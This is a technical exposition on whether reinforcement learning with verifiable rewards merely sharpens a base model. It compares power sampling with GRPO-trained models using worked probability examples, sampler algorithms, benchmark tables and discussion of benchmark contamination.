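For a right-or-wrong reward, accuracy rises with α as long as correct responses have a higher average log-probability than wrong ones. Both averages are taken under the power distribution at the current α, so which one is higher can change as α grows. Suppose three correct responses have probability 0.20 each, one wrong response has 0.25, and 150 other wrong responses have 0.001 each. Accuracy is 60% in the base model and rises to 66% at α = 2, because sharpening nearly eliminates the 150 unlikely errors. It then falls to 55% at α = 4 and 24% at α = 10, as probability concentrates on the most probable response,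 which is wrong.

A student that only approximates the power distribution loses some of the gain. Tomihari and Sato prove that, for a reward between 0 and 1, the lost gain is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence from the power distribution to the student.

They tested the method with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training on responses to 500 problems and evaluating on MATH-500. Power sampling raised the original model's accuracy from 50.8% to 71.4%. The trained model scored 64.3% with ordinary sampling and 72.2% at a token-level temperature of 0.25, roughly matching power sampling with much less computation. However, the original model already scored 68.3% at the same temperature, most of the way to its score with power sampling. Power sampling from a randomly initialized network raised the likelihood of its output but left its accuracy at zero.

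### Why a right-or-wrong reward gives something else

RLVR uses a reward with only two values, so the reward can be a linear function of log-probability only if all correct responses to a prompt are equally likely and all wrong responses are equally likely. Otherwise, the ideal result of RLVR is not a power of the base model.

Suppose a base model gives one wrong response a probability of 0.5 and two correct responses probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2. Let the reward multiply the weight of each correct response by ten, which corresponds to β of about 0.43:

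| | Base model | Tenfold reward factor | Power, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong response | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| First correct response | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Second correct response | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.02 |

The reward raises accuracy from 50% to 91% and moves the wrong response from the most likely to the least likely, while keeping the ratio between the correct responses at 3 to 2. The power distribution lowers accuracy from 50% to 13% and changes that ratio to about 5 to 1.

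*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) proves both properties in general. Responses with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio for any β. A correct response overtakes a more probable wrong one once β falls below one divided by the difference in their log-probabilities. In the example, this happens at a β of about 1.96 for the first correct response and 1.09 for the second.

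*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes the ideal optimum as a filter. As β approaches zero, the filter removes every response the checker rejects and keeps the rest in the base model's proportions, which here are 0.6 and 0.4. It also keeps responses that reach the right final number by faulty reasoning.

The ideal optimum does not support the coverage claim. At β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the reward multiplies the weight of a correct response by about 10⁴³⁴. A correct response with a base probability of 10⁻²⁸ would become almost certain, even if every other response were wrong. The optimum also never lowers the chance of success on a training prompt, so it cannot lower pass@k on that prompt for any k. When a base model overtakes its trained counterpart at large k, as Yue and colleagues observed, training must have either missed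 this optimum or produced gains that did not carry over to new problems.

### The case for sharpening in real training

Defenders of the sharpening view can reply that real training does not reach this optimum, because it runs for a limited number of steps and learns only from responses the model samples. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* also points out that many recipes omit the KL penalty. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that, without the penalty, every distribution containing only correct responses is optimal. An even split among correct responses and complete collapse onto one of them are then equally optimal, and the outcome depends on the course of training.

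That course favours responses that are already likely. Imagine a model with a separate adjustable score for each response to a single prompt. Li and colleagues give the rate at which exact gradient training changes the ratio between two correct responses with current probabilities q₁ and q₂:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{q_1}{q_2} = (q_1 - q_2)(1 - V),$$

where V is the model's current accuracy. The likelier response pulls further ahead until accuracy reaches 100%.

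In the three-response example, this rule gives the correct responses probabilities of 0.63 and 0.27 when accuracy reaches 91%, compared with 0.55 and 0.36 at the ideal optimum. At 99% accuracy, their probabilities are 0.82 and 0.17. The ratio between them matches a power of about 2 at 91% accuracy and almost 4 at 99%. But the wrong response has fallen from most likely to least likely, so no single power describes all three probabilities.

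Training spreads probability more evenly among wrong responses. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* that it penalizes likely errors more strongly than unlikely ones. Under the same gradient rule, the log-ratio of two wrong responses' probabilities changes at a rate of −V(q₁ − q₂), so the likelier error's advantage shrinks. Raising the distribution to a power above one would increase that advantage.

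Sampling adds a further bias because the algorithm can reward only the responses it samples. Gai and colleagues prove that a correct response with a higher base probability is therefore more likely to gain probability during training. They also prove that, when the algorithm has access to every correct response, each one gains probability in proportion to what it had. This does not sharpen the distribution among correct responses, because their ratios stay the same.

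Lochab and colleagues analyze how training affects rare correct responses. If the algorithm draws eight responses per prompt, a response with probability 0.001 appears in fewer than 1% of batches. In the other batches it receives no reward, and its probability falls as those of other responses rise. In a small simulation with three correct outputs, training concentrated probability on the output that was most likely at the start. When all three started out equally likely, sampling noise determined which one became dominant.

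Penalizing wrong responses can have a similar effect. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) finds that lowering the probability of a wrong response can raise the probability of correct ones, but that the model's greedy response gains the most. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) proves that a model rewarded for agreeing with the majority answer, without a checker, converges on its initial majority answer as long as the majority never changes during training.

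These results require some care when applied to long responses. The gradient rule depends on the difference between two probabilities, which is practically zero for individual 600-token responses. Lochab and colleagues therefore treat each "response" as a group of solutions that use the same strategy. In a real network, updates also spread between similar responses, because their probabilities depend on the same parameters. The theory predicts that training will favour common strategies, which the power distribution can suppress when their probability is spread over many wordings.

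### Objectives that spread probability differently

How much a model sharpens also depends on the objective. Matrenok, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training*, studied training that maximizes pass@k with a KL penalty. They prove that the optimum is still a tilted distribution, but with a different effective penalty for each prompt:

$$\beta_{\text{eff}}(x) = \frac{\beta}{k\,(1 - p^*(x))^{k-1}},$$

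where p*(x) is the optimal model's accuracy on that prompt. When accuracy is already high, extra attempts make a further improvement nearly worthless, so the effective penalty becomes very large. On hard prompts it becomes smaller than β.

With β = 0.5, the formula gives these accuracies for an easy and a hard prompt:

| | Base model | Optimum for k = 1 | Optimum for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy prompt | 90% | 98.5% | 90.1% |
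| Hard prompt | 1% | 6.9% | 24.4% |

Training for one attempt makes success on the easy prompt nearly certain. Training for four attempts leaves the probability of success on that prompt almost unchanged, but raises it much further on the hard prompt.

Matrenok and colleagues used the result to convert ordinary training methods into pass@k methods. They estimated the starting model's accuracy on each prompt and adjusted the reward or the KL penalty accordingly. They trained a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on MATH problems and tested them on the harder AIME 2026 competition. Training with k = 1 gave gains that shrank as the number of test attempts grew. Training with k = 2 or 4 usually gained less on single attempts but did better with many attempts. The same pattern appeared on programming problems with GRPO without a KL penalty, a case their proofs do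 not cover. Some of the loss of coverage after RLVR therefore comes from rewarding single attempts, and developers can reduce it without abandoning reinforcement learning.

A pass@k objective moves effort between prompts, but its optimum preserves the relative probabilities of the correct responses to each prompt. Changing them requires a reward that differs between correct responses. GX-Chen and colleagues subtract β times the log-probability from the reward of each good response and add a constant, which makes all good responses equally likely at the optimum. In the three-response example, with the constant set by the likelier correct response, the wrong response ends with probability 0.08 and the two correct ones with 0.46 each. Because this reward subtracts log-probability, whereas self-reward adds it, it cancels the base model's differences in probability among correct responses instead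 of amplifying them.

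## Power sampling from base models compared with reinforcement learning

The ideal result of RLVR is generally not a power of the base model's distribution, but different distributions can still be equally accurate. Karan and Du tested whether approximate sampling from the power distribution makes an untuned model as accurate as one trained with GRPO. Ji and colleagues read the results as strong support for the view that the reasoning ability credited to reinforcement learning is already latent in the base model. How strongly the results support this view depends on the trained models and benchmarks used in the comparison.

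### How the sampler works

The sampler uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which dates from 1953. It keeps one current response and repeatedly proposes a changed version, which it accepts or rejects. After enough steps, the current response follows the target distribution, here the power distribution. Each decision needs only the ratio of two responses' probabilities, in which the intractable sum over all responses cancels.

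Starting from a poor complete response could require an enormous number of steps. Karan and Du therefore build the response in blocks of 192 tokens and revise it as it grows:

1. The base model extends the current text by one block, sampling each token at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The program picks a cut point uniformly at random anywhere in the text so far, including earlier blocks.
3. It keeps everything before the cut and generates the rest again, also at a temperature of 1/4.
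4. It accepts the new version or keeps the old one, according to the Metropolis–Hastings rule.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, it adds the next block.

During the first block, the target is the power distribution over texts of 192 tokens. Each later block adds 192 tokens to that length, up to a limit of 3,072 tokens, or 16 blocks. A response can end earlier if the model generates the end token.

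Write y for the current text, y′ for the proposed one, and q(y′ | y) for the probability of proposing y′ from y. The program accepts y′ with probability

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(y')^{\alpha}}{p(y)^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{q(y \mid y')}{q(y' \mid y)}\right\}.$$

The first fraction favours text that is more probable under the base model. The second corrects for the proposal method generating some texts more often than others.

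Karan and Du set α to 4 and proposed tokens at a temperature of 1/α, which simplifies the rule. The proposal probability of the regenerated tokens is then their base probability raised to α and divided by the normalizers $Z_t$ from token-level cooling. The powered probabilities cancel, leaving only the normalizers from the cut point m onward:

$$A = \min\left\{1,\; \prod_{t \ge m}\frac{Z_t(y'_{<t})}{Z_t(y_{<t})}\right\} = \min\left\{1,\; \exp\Big[(\alpha-1)\Big(\sum_{t \ge m} H_\alpha(y_{<t}) - \sum_{t \ge m} H_\alpha(y'_{<t})\Big)\Big]\right\}.$$

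Here $H_\alpha(y_{<t})$ is the Rényi entropy of the next-token distribution after the prefix $y_{<t}$. The program always accepts a new ending with lower total entropy than the old one. If the total is one nat higher, it accepts the new ending only about 5% of the time at α = 4.

The four-response example shows how this corrects cooled sampling. At α = 2, cooling proposes the response starting with *a* 30.8% of the time and one starting with *b* 69.2% of the time. If every cut falls at the first token, the program accepts every proposed move from *b* to *a* but a third of those from *a* to *b*. In the long run, it spends 57.1% of its steps on the response starting with *a*, which is that response's share under the power distribution.

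### What the sampling costs

When the text has k blocks of B tokens, a random cut leaves an average of kB/2 tokens to regenerate. The program does this N times per block, so for a response of T tokens, the expected number of generated tokens is

$$N\sum_{k=1}^{T/B}\frac{kB}{2} \approx \frac{N T^2}{4B}.$$

Dividing by T gives the number of tokens generated relative to ordinary sampling, NT/(4B). Karan and Du's power-sampled answers to MATH-500 averaged 679 tokens, so with N = 10 and B = 192, power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

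The approximation is accurate only for responses with many blocks. A response of 679 tokens has only four, and adding up the four stages directly gives about 13.5 times the compute. This multiple grows with length, to about 40 times for a response that fills all 3,072 tokens.

Karan and Du compare the 8.84 figure with training. One pass of GRPO over the same number of problems, with eight responses to each, generates about as many tokens as power sampling. Training takes more compute in practice because it uses more problems and often 16 responses to each. However, a developer trains the model once, while power sampling requires extra compute for every response.

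### Results on four benchmarks

Karan and Du tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini-instruct. The Phi model was already instruction-tuned, so it is a "base" model only in the sense that sampling and GRPO started from it.

MATH-500 contains 500 competition mathematics problems. HumanEval has 164 programming problems with unit tests, and GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions with multiple-choice answers. AlpacaEval 2.0 has 805 general requests. Another language model compares each response with one from GPT-4-turbo, and the score is how often the response wins, corrected for length. The first three columns below give accuracy in percent, and the last gives the AlpacaEval score.

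| | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | | | | |
| Base | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 1.61 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 | 2.09 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 | 2.88 |
| GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 | 2.38 |
| **Qwen2.5-7B** | | | | |
| Base | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 | 7.05 |
| Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 | 5.29 |
| Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 | 8.59 |
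| GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 | 7.62 |
| **Phi-3.5-mini-instruct** | | | | |
| Base | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 | 14.82 |
| Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 | 18.15 |
| Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 | 17.65 |
| GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 | 16.74 |

Most of power sampling's improvement over the base model comes from lowering the temperature alone. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, lowering the temperature raises accuracy by 19.4 percentage points, and power sampling adds another 5.8. Lowering the temperature accounts for more than 60% of the gain in eight of the nine comparisons on the first three benchmarks. The exception is Phi-3.5 on GPQA, where it accounts for about a fifth.

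Low-temperature sampling is therefore a better reference point than the base score. On MATH-500, GRPO scores 9.5 points higher than low-temperature sampling for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 11.2 points higher for Qwen2.5-7B. Power sampling closes about 60% of the first gap and about 70% of the second, but it takes at least roughly nine times as much computation per response.

Some of the other differences are only a few questions. On GPQA, GRPO answers two more questions correctly than power sampling for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On HumanEval, power sampling solves six more problems than GRPO for the same model and ten more for Qwen2.5-7B. The two Qwen models also have identical base scores on both benchmarks, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. An error would affect the gains over the base model, but not the comparison between power sampling and GRPO.

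### Several attempts, response length and the exponent

Power sampling did better than GRPO when given more than one attempt per problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's at every k above 1, and higher than the base model's until the two curves met at large k. The results on GPQA were similar. On HumanEval, GRPO stayed ahead of the base model until k = 16. Karan and Du suggest that a loss of diversity shows up at larger k in programming because many different programs can pass the same tests.

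These curves compare the methods at equal numbers of attempts, but power sampling uses more computation per attempt. Karan and Du estimate that 16 power samples on MATH-500 take as many tokens as about 141 ordinary responses. Even so, power sampling's curve does not flatten as early as GRPO's. This difference suggests that the two methods produce different distributions, even where their single-response accuracy is close. GRPO's responses clustered tightly at the top of the range of average log-probability per token under the base model, while the power samples were more spread out.

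Power sampling and GRPO produced responses of similar length. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 679 tokens with power sampling and 671 after GRPO, compared with 600 with ordinary sampling. Karan and Du found this surprising because power sampling doesn't explicitly reward longer responses. A longer response usually has a lower total probability, so one might expect power sampling to shorten answers.

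Of the exponents tried on MATH-500, α = 4 gave the highest accuracy, though results changed little above α = 2. This stability makes it less worrying that the exponent was tuned on a benchmark also used for the main comparison. The stability may be due more to the sampler than to the power distribution, since *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) reports that such samplers do not converge on their target at realistic budgets.

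The number of revision steps mattered more. With no revisions, the procedure is low-temperature sampling. Two revisions per block raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points, and going from two to ten added at most another 3 to 4 points. Accuracy stayed roughly flat beyond ten revisions.

### How strong the trained models were

Karan and Du trained all their GRPO models only on the training problems of MATH, the dataset from which MATH-500 comes. These models' HumanEval scores therefore measure how well mathematics training carries over to programming, not how power sampling compares with the reinforcement learning on programming tasks that a developer would normally use to improve a model's code.

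GRPO training of Phi-3.5 largely failed. It raised accuracy on MATH-500 by only 0.6 points, even though the training problems came from the same dataset. Lowering the original model's sampling temperature raised it by 7.8 points. On HumanEval, training reduced accuracy from 21.3% to 13.4%. In one example, the task was to keep the strings that start with a given prefix, but the trained model's code looked for the prefix written twice. Power sampling's largest reported lead over GRPO, 59.8 points, comes from this model on HumanEval, and much of it reflects the failed training.

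The Qwen models are better evidence because GRPO clearly improved them, but their training seems to have been mild by later standards. GRPO lengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers by only 71 tokens on average. When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base a year later, the median response length grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens during training. Karan and Du therefore compared power sampling with models that had not learned to reason at length.

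The base model's score also depends heavily on the prompt. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with and without the official chat template, the markup that surrounds a user's message. Under greedy decoding, the model scored 50.6% with the template and 72.2% without it. They concluded that much of this model's apparent gain from reinforcement learning comes from adapting to the template.

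Their token limit and other settings differed from Karan and Du's, so the scores are not directly comparable. But changing the prompt changed the untuned model's score by more than 20 points, nearly as much as power sampling did. A claim that sampling or training adds 25 points therefore needs a baseline measured with a prompt that suits the base model.

### Memorized benchmark problems

The Qwen models' pretraining data may also have included MATH-500. Wu and colleagues tested for this by giving models the first part of a problem to complete. Given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed the original question about perfect powers of 2²⁴ word for word and then solved it correctly. Llama 3.1 8B generated a different question.

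The table gives the results for prompts containing the first 60% of each problem. A completion counts only if it matches the rest of the problem exactly.

| Model | Benchmark | Exact completion | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MATH-500 | 21.2% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% |
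| Llama 3.1 8B | LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% |

The LiveMathBench problems were released in May 2025, after the models. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could not complete any of them, so an ability to guess how mathematics questions continue does not explain its results on MATH-500.

Power sampling favours high-probability responses, and a memorized solution is likely to have a high probability, so memorization could make sharpening look more useful than it would be on new problems. The same is true of GRPO, so contamination doesn't necessarily favour one method over the other. But it does make high accuracy weaker evidence of a latent ability to reason.

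Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its MATH-500 accuracy still rose noticeably. They attribute this to GRPO's limit on each update, which in their example kept a token's probability between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. For a token with probability 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which it can never reach, so random updates raise the probability of such tokens on average. This is a kind of sharpening that uses no information about which answers are correct.

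Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that could not have been in the training data. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model, while random rewards did not reliably improve it. With correct rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average score exceeded the starting model's best score among 16 responses. The starting model might have produced equally good answers with more attempts, but sharpening without a useful reward did not produce them.

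In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the retrieval of memorized answers to the middle layers of a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with misleading rewards. By strengthening or weakening particular neurons there, they could raise or lower the gains on contaminated benchmarks. They also repeated the completion test on other models and found the same contamination pattern in Qwen3-8B, but not in Llama 3.1 8B or OLMo 2 7B.

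*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) concludes more generally that a model may score higher on a familiar benchmark only because it gives known answers more reliably, without getting better at unfamiliar problems. None of these contamination studies tested power sampling, so they do not show how much of its gain comes from memory. Memorized mathematics problems also cannot directly explain the gains on HumanEval and GPQA, although those benchmarks could be contaminated too.

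### A test on harder problems

Zhang and colleagues compared power sampling with stronger RLVR models in October 2026. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base, Qwen3-8B-Base and Llama-3.2-3B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. They then ran Karan and Du's sampler on the untuned models with the same exponent, 16 blocks and ten steps per block. They set the limit at 8,192 tokens, so each block was longer than in the original experiment.

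They averaged ordinary and power sampling over eight runs and ran greedy decoding once. All figures are single-response accuracy in percent:

| Benchmark | Model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 89.3 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 59.3 |
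| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Base | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B-Base | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 26.3 |

On MATH-500, power sampling gained between 2.35 and 3.50 points over ordinary sampling. The ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6 and excluded the least likely tokens, so these gains are more comparable to Karan and Du's gains over low-temperature sampling, which ranged from 3.0 to 7.8 points on the same benchmark, than to their 25-point gain. The new gains are near the bottom of that range or slightly below it.

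The comparison with reinforcement learning changed much more. With stronger RLVR training, power sampling fell 9.6 to 10.9 points short of the trained models on MATH-500, recovering between 18% and 27% of their gain over ordinary sampling. The same paper recovered most of the gain by using the trained model's token choices at a small fraction of positions.

Power sampling did not consistently improve results on AIME. It clearly beat ordinary sampling in only one of the four comparisons, Qwen3-4B-Base on AIME 2025, where it produced ten more correct answers among 240 responses. Greedy decoding did about as well there with a fraction of the compute. On the 90 problems from 2022 to 2024, the same model scored 10.0% with both power sampling and ordinary sampling.

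Power sampling also raised the share of AIME responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. These increases probably explain only a small part of the gap to RLVR, because accuracy would have risen by one or two points if the extra unfinished responses had been correct as often as the finished ones.

Zhang and colleagues also restricted the revisions to positions where a classifier predicted a large difference between the base and trained models, but this did not help the sampler find better continuations. On the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 9.8% with this restriction, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling. With 16 attempts, it solved 24.2% of the problems instead of 30.0%.

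Contamination affects this test too. Wu and colleagues found that, given the first 60% of a problem's text, Qwen3-4B-Base could complete the rest exactly for 21.8% of MATH-500 problems, and Qwen3-8B-Base for 32.0%. But memorization does not predict where power sampling worked. Llama-3.2-3B had the largest gain on MATH-500, although another Llama model showed little sign of having memorized the benchmark. Qwen3-4B-Base could complete five of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and none from AIME 2025, yet power sampling helped it only on AIME 2025. With 30 problems per year, this is weak evidence that power sampling does more than retrieve memorized answers.

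### Other replications and the response from Karan and Du

Other groups have reproduced the original pattern with related samplers. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a sampler that concentrates revisions on parts of the response where the model is uncertain. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 75.8% on MATH-500, 62.2% on HumanEval and 42.4% on GPQA. All three scores are slightly higher than Karan and Du's, but the MATH-500 score is below the 78.5% they reported for GRPO.

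*Power-SMC* (2026) tested a different power sampler on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and it matched or exceeded the accuracy of the Metropolis–Hastings sampler on 13. The two samplers' pass@k curves also matched, while models trained with reinforcement learning stopped benefiting from additional attempts. This supports Karan and Du's finding that power sampling preserves more diversity than GRPO.

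Zhou and colleagues' results conflict most directly with those of Zhang and colleagues. They kept Karan and Du's algorithm but chose cut points where the model's uncertainty had just increased. They tested five models, including Qwen3-8B-Base, and reported consistent improvements over earlier samplers and RL-trained models on MATH-500, HumanEval, GPQA and AIME 2026. In most settings, their sampler also beat generating several ordinary responses and choosing the best one with the same token budget, so the extra computation alone does not explain its results.

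Zhang and colleagues used random cut points and earlier AIME competitions, so the two sets of results can both be correct. Better cut points might make power sampling effective on hard problems. How it compares with reinforcement learning would still depend on the trained model, as the difference between Karan and Du's GRPO models and the later ones shows. Neither group tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so their results don't show whether the comparison holds for much larger frontier models.

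Karan and Du presented their paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026. The conference abstract and Karan's slides both repeat the claim that power sampling nearly matches or even outperforms reinforcement learning on a wide variety of tasks. But Karan added a footnote to the slides' question of whether reinforcement learning merely sharpens the base model: "Sharpening dominance can depend on the setting". The talk does not address the larger gap that Zhang and colleagues found, because their results came later, in October 2026.

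## Faster samplers for power and tilted distributions

Karan and Du's sampler revises a single response many times, and each revision must finish before the next one starts. This is slow on a graphics processor, which can extend dozens of texts by one token in little more time than it takes to extend one. Several samplers published in 2026 therefore generate many texts in parallel. Others continue to revise a single response but choose more carefully where to revise it. Both approaches build on earlier methods for sampling from distributions tilted towards an external reward.

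### Estimating the lookahead factor from rollouts

Ji and colleagues generate the response from left to right, replacing the lookahead factor in the exact next-token rule with an estimate. For each candidate token, they sample M continuations, called rollouts, raise each rollout's probability to the power α − 1, and average the results. This average is unbiased, but the resulting next-token probabilities are biased, because each is a ratio of two estimates and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages.

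Suppose tokens *a* and *b* each have probability 0.5, and α = 2. Token *a* has one possible continuation, so its lookahead factor is 1. Token *b* has two, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, so its factor is 0.82. The power distribution then gives *a* a probability of 1/1.82, or 54.9%. With one rollout per token, the estimate of *b*'s factor is 0.9 nine times out of ten and 0.1 otherwise. The program gives *a* a probability of 52.6% in the first case and 90.9% in the second, for an average of 56.5%. With two rollouts per token, the average is 55.5%.

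The error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/M, so a program can estimate how large it is and subtract it. Ji and colleagues do this with the jackknife, a classical statistical correction. If $\hat p$ is the estimate from all M rollouts and $\hat p_{-s}$ is the estimate without rollout s, the corrected value is

$$\hat p_{\text{JK}} = M\hat p - \frac{M-1}{M}\sum_{s=1}^{M}\hat p_{-s}.$$

With two rollouts in the example, the corrected average is 54.6%, which cuts the error from 0.6 to 0.3 percentage points. In general, the remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/M². Removing the correction lowered accuracy by an average of 4.3 points across three models and three benchmarks.

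These rates are informative only once M is large enough for the rollouts to include the continuations that contribute most to the estimate. At α = 4, the estimate cubes each rollout's probability. If the log-probabilities of two rollouts differ by 5 nats, the more probable one counts about three million times as much, so a single rollout can dominate an average of eight. Ji and colleagues derive worst-case error bounds that grow exponentially with the number of remaining tokens, although they expect real models to do much better.

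Running rollouts for every token would be too slow, so the tested version works with blocks of 192 tokens. The sampler draws several candidate blocks from the model and keeps the eight most probable. It then generates eight rollouts of up to 192 tokens from each and chooses a block using the estimated power probabilities. This adds errors that more rollouts cannot remove, because the sampler ignores all other blocks and everything beyond the end of the rollouts. It approaches the power distribution only if the number of candidates, the number of rollouts and the rollout length all increase.

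Each block takes two rounds of parallel generation, one for the candidates and one for the rollouts. Ji and colleagues found that the whole process took 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as ordinary sampling. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the average time per problem fell from 2.5 minutes with the Metropolis–Hastings sampler to 0.22 minutes. The smallest reduction was for DeepSeek-Math-7B on GPQA, where the average time fell from 0.63 to 0.25 minutes.

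The method saves time but not computation. With eight candidates and 64 rollouts, it generates 72 tokens for every token it keeps if all the rollouts run to full length, compared with about 13.5 for Metropolis–Hastings on an average MATH-500 answer. Because it runs in parallel, it benefits a single user with an idle processor but might not help on a busy server.

The rollout method was at least as accurate as the Metropolis–Hastings sampler in every comparison. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it scored 75.8% on MATH-500, 60.4% on HumanEval and 40.9% on GPQA, which is 1.0 to 3.1 points higher than the Metropolis–Hastings sampler. The largest difference was on HumanEval with Qwen2.5-32B, where the rollout method scored 79.3% and the Metropolis–Hastings sampler scored 56.7%. Two samplers that had both reached the same distribution would not differ by 22.6 points, so at least one must have been far from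 it.

Majority voting, a simpler method, did nearly as well as rollout sampling in several cases. Ji and colleagues generated 16 ordinary responses per problem and took a majority vote over the final answers. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, voting scored 78.9%, ahead of both rollout sampling and the GRPO model's 78.5%. Rollout sampling scored higher than voting in the other eight comparisons on untuned models, by less than two points in four of them.

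It is also unclear how much the lookahead contributes. Extending the rollouts from 48 to 384 tokens raised MATH-500 accuracy only from 74.8% to 76.2%, and at 768 tokens it was back at 74.8%. Block length mattered more. Longer blocks give the program fewer chances to choose between candidates, and accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.4% when blocks grew from 192 to 768 tokens.

### Weighting many responses in parallel

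*Power-SMC* uses sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial responses at once and gives each a weight. The program can draw the next token from any distribution q that gives some probability to every token the model might produce. It then multiplies the weight of that partial response by

$$\omega_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha}}{q(y_t \mid y_{<t})}.$$

The product of these factors over a whole response is $p(y)^\alpha/q(y)$. This ratio corrects for the difference between the distribution that produced the response and the power distribution.

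If the program samples at a temperature of 1/α, then q is $p^\alpha/Z_t$, where $Z_t$ is the normalizer from token-level cooling. Substituting this into the formula gives

$$\omega_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha}}{p(y_t \mid y_{<t})^{\alpha}/Z_t(y_{<t})} = Z_t(y_{<t}).$$

*Sharpen Without Search* corrects cooled samples with the same weights, which penalize responses that pass through uncertain steps.

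The earlier four-response model, in which *a* (probability 0.4) has one continuation and *b* (probability 0.6) has three, shows how this works. At α = 4, cooling chooses *a* only 16.5% of the time, compared with 84.2% under the power distribution. Suppose the program runs four partial responses, and one begins with *a*:

| Partial response | First token | Weight after the first token | Factor for the second token | Share of the total weight |
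|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* | 0.155 | 1 | 90.0% |
| 2 | *b* | 0.155 | 1/27 | 3.3% |
| 3 | *b* | 0.155 | 1/27 | 3.3% |
| 4 | *b* | 0.155 | 1/27 | 3.3% |

The first factor is 0.4⁴ + 0.6⁴, or 0.155, for all four. After *b*, each of the three possible tokens has probability 1/3, so the second factor is 3 × (1/3)⁴, or 1/27.

When a few responses have most of the weight, computation on the others is largely wasted. The effective sample size measures this as one divided by the sum of the squared shares. Here it is 1/(0.9² + 3 × 0.033²), or about 1.2 out of 4. When it falls below half the number of responses, the program resamples by copying responses with high weights, dropping those with low weights, and making all the weights equal again. In this example, resampling produces three or four copies of the response starting with *a*.

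Resampling cannot recover an opening that the sampler never drew. With four partial responses, there is a 49% chance that none begins with *a*. Overall, the sampler returns the response starting with *a* about 47% of the time. With 64 partial responses, this rises to about 83%, close to the correct 84.2%. As the number of partial responses grows, the output distribution converges to the power distribution.

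The experiments in *Power-SMC* used 64 partial responses and checked the effective sample size every 64 tokens. After a typical resampling, the 64 copies came from only about 14 distinct responses. The sampler also never revises earlier text, so it cannot return to a good opening that it dropped because the first few hundred tokens looked unpromising. The Metropolis–Hastings sampler can still revise its opening later.

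The program raises the exponent gradually from 1 to 4 over the first 100 tokens so that it doesn't drop openings too early. At each increase, it multiplies a partial response's weight by the response's probability so far, raised to the size of the increase. Together, these corrections apply the full exponent, so the final target stays the same. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gradual increase raised accuracy from 74.0% to 76.2%. Accuracy without resampling was 72.6%.

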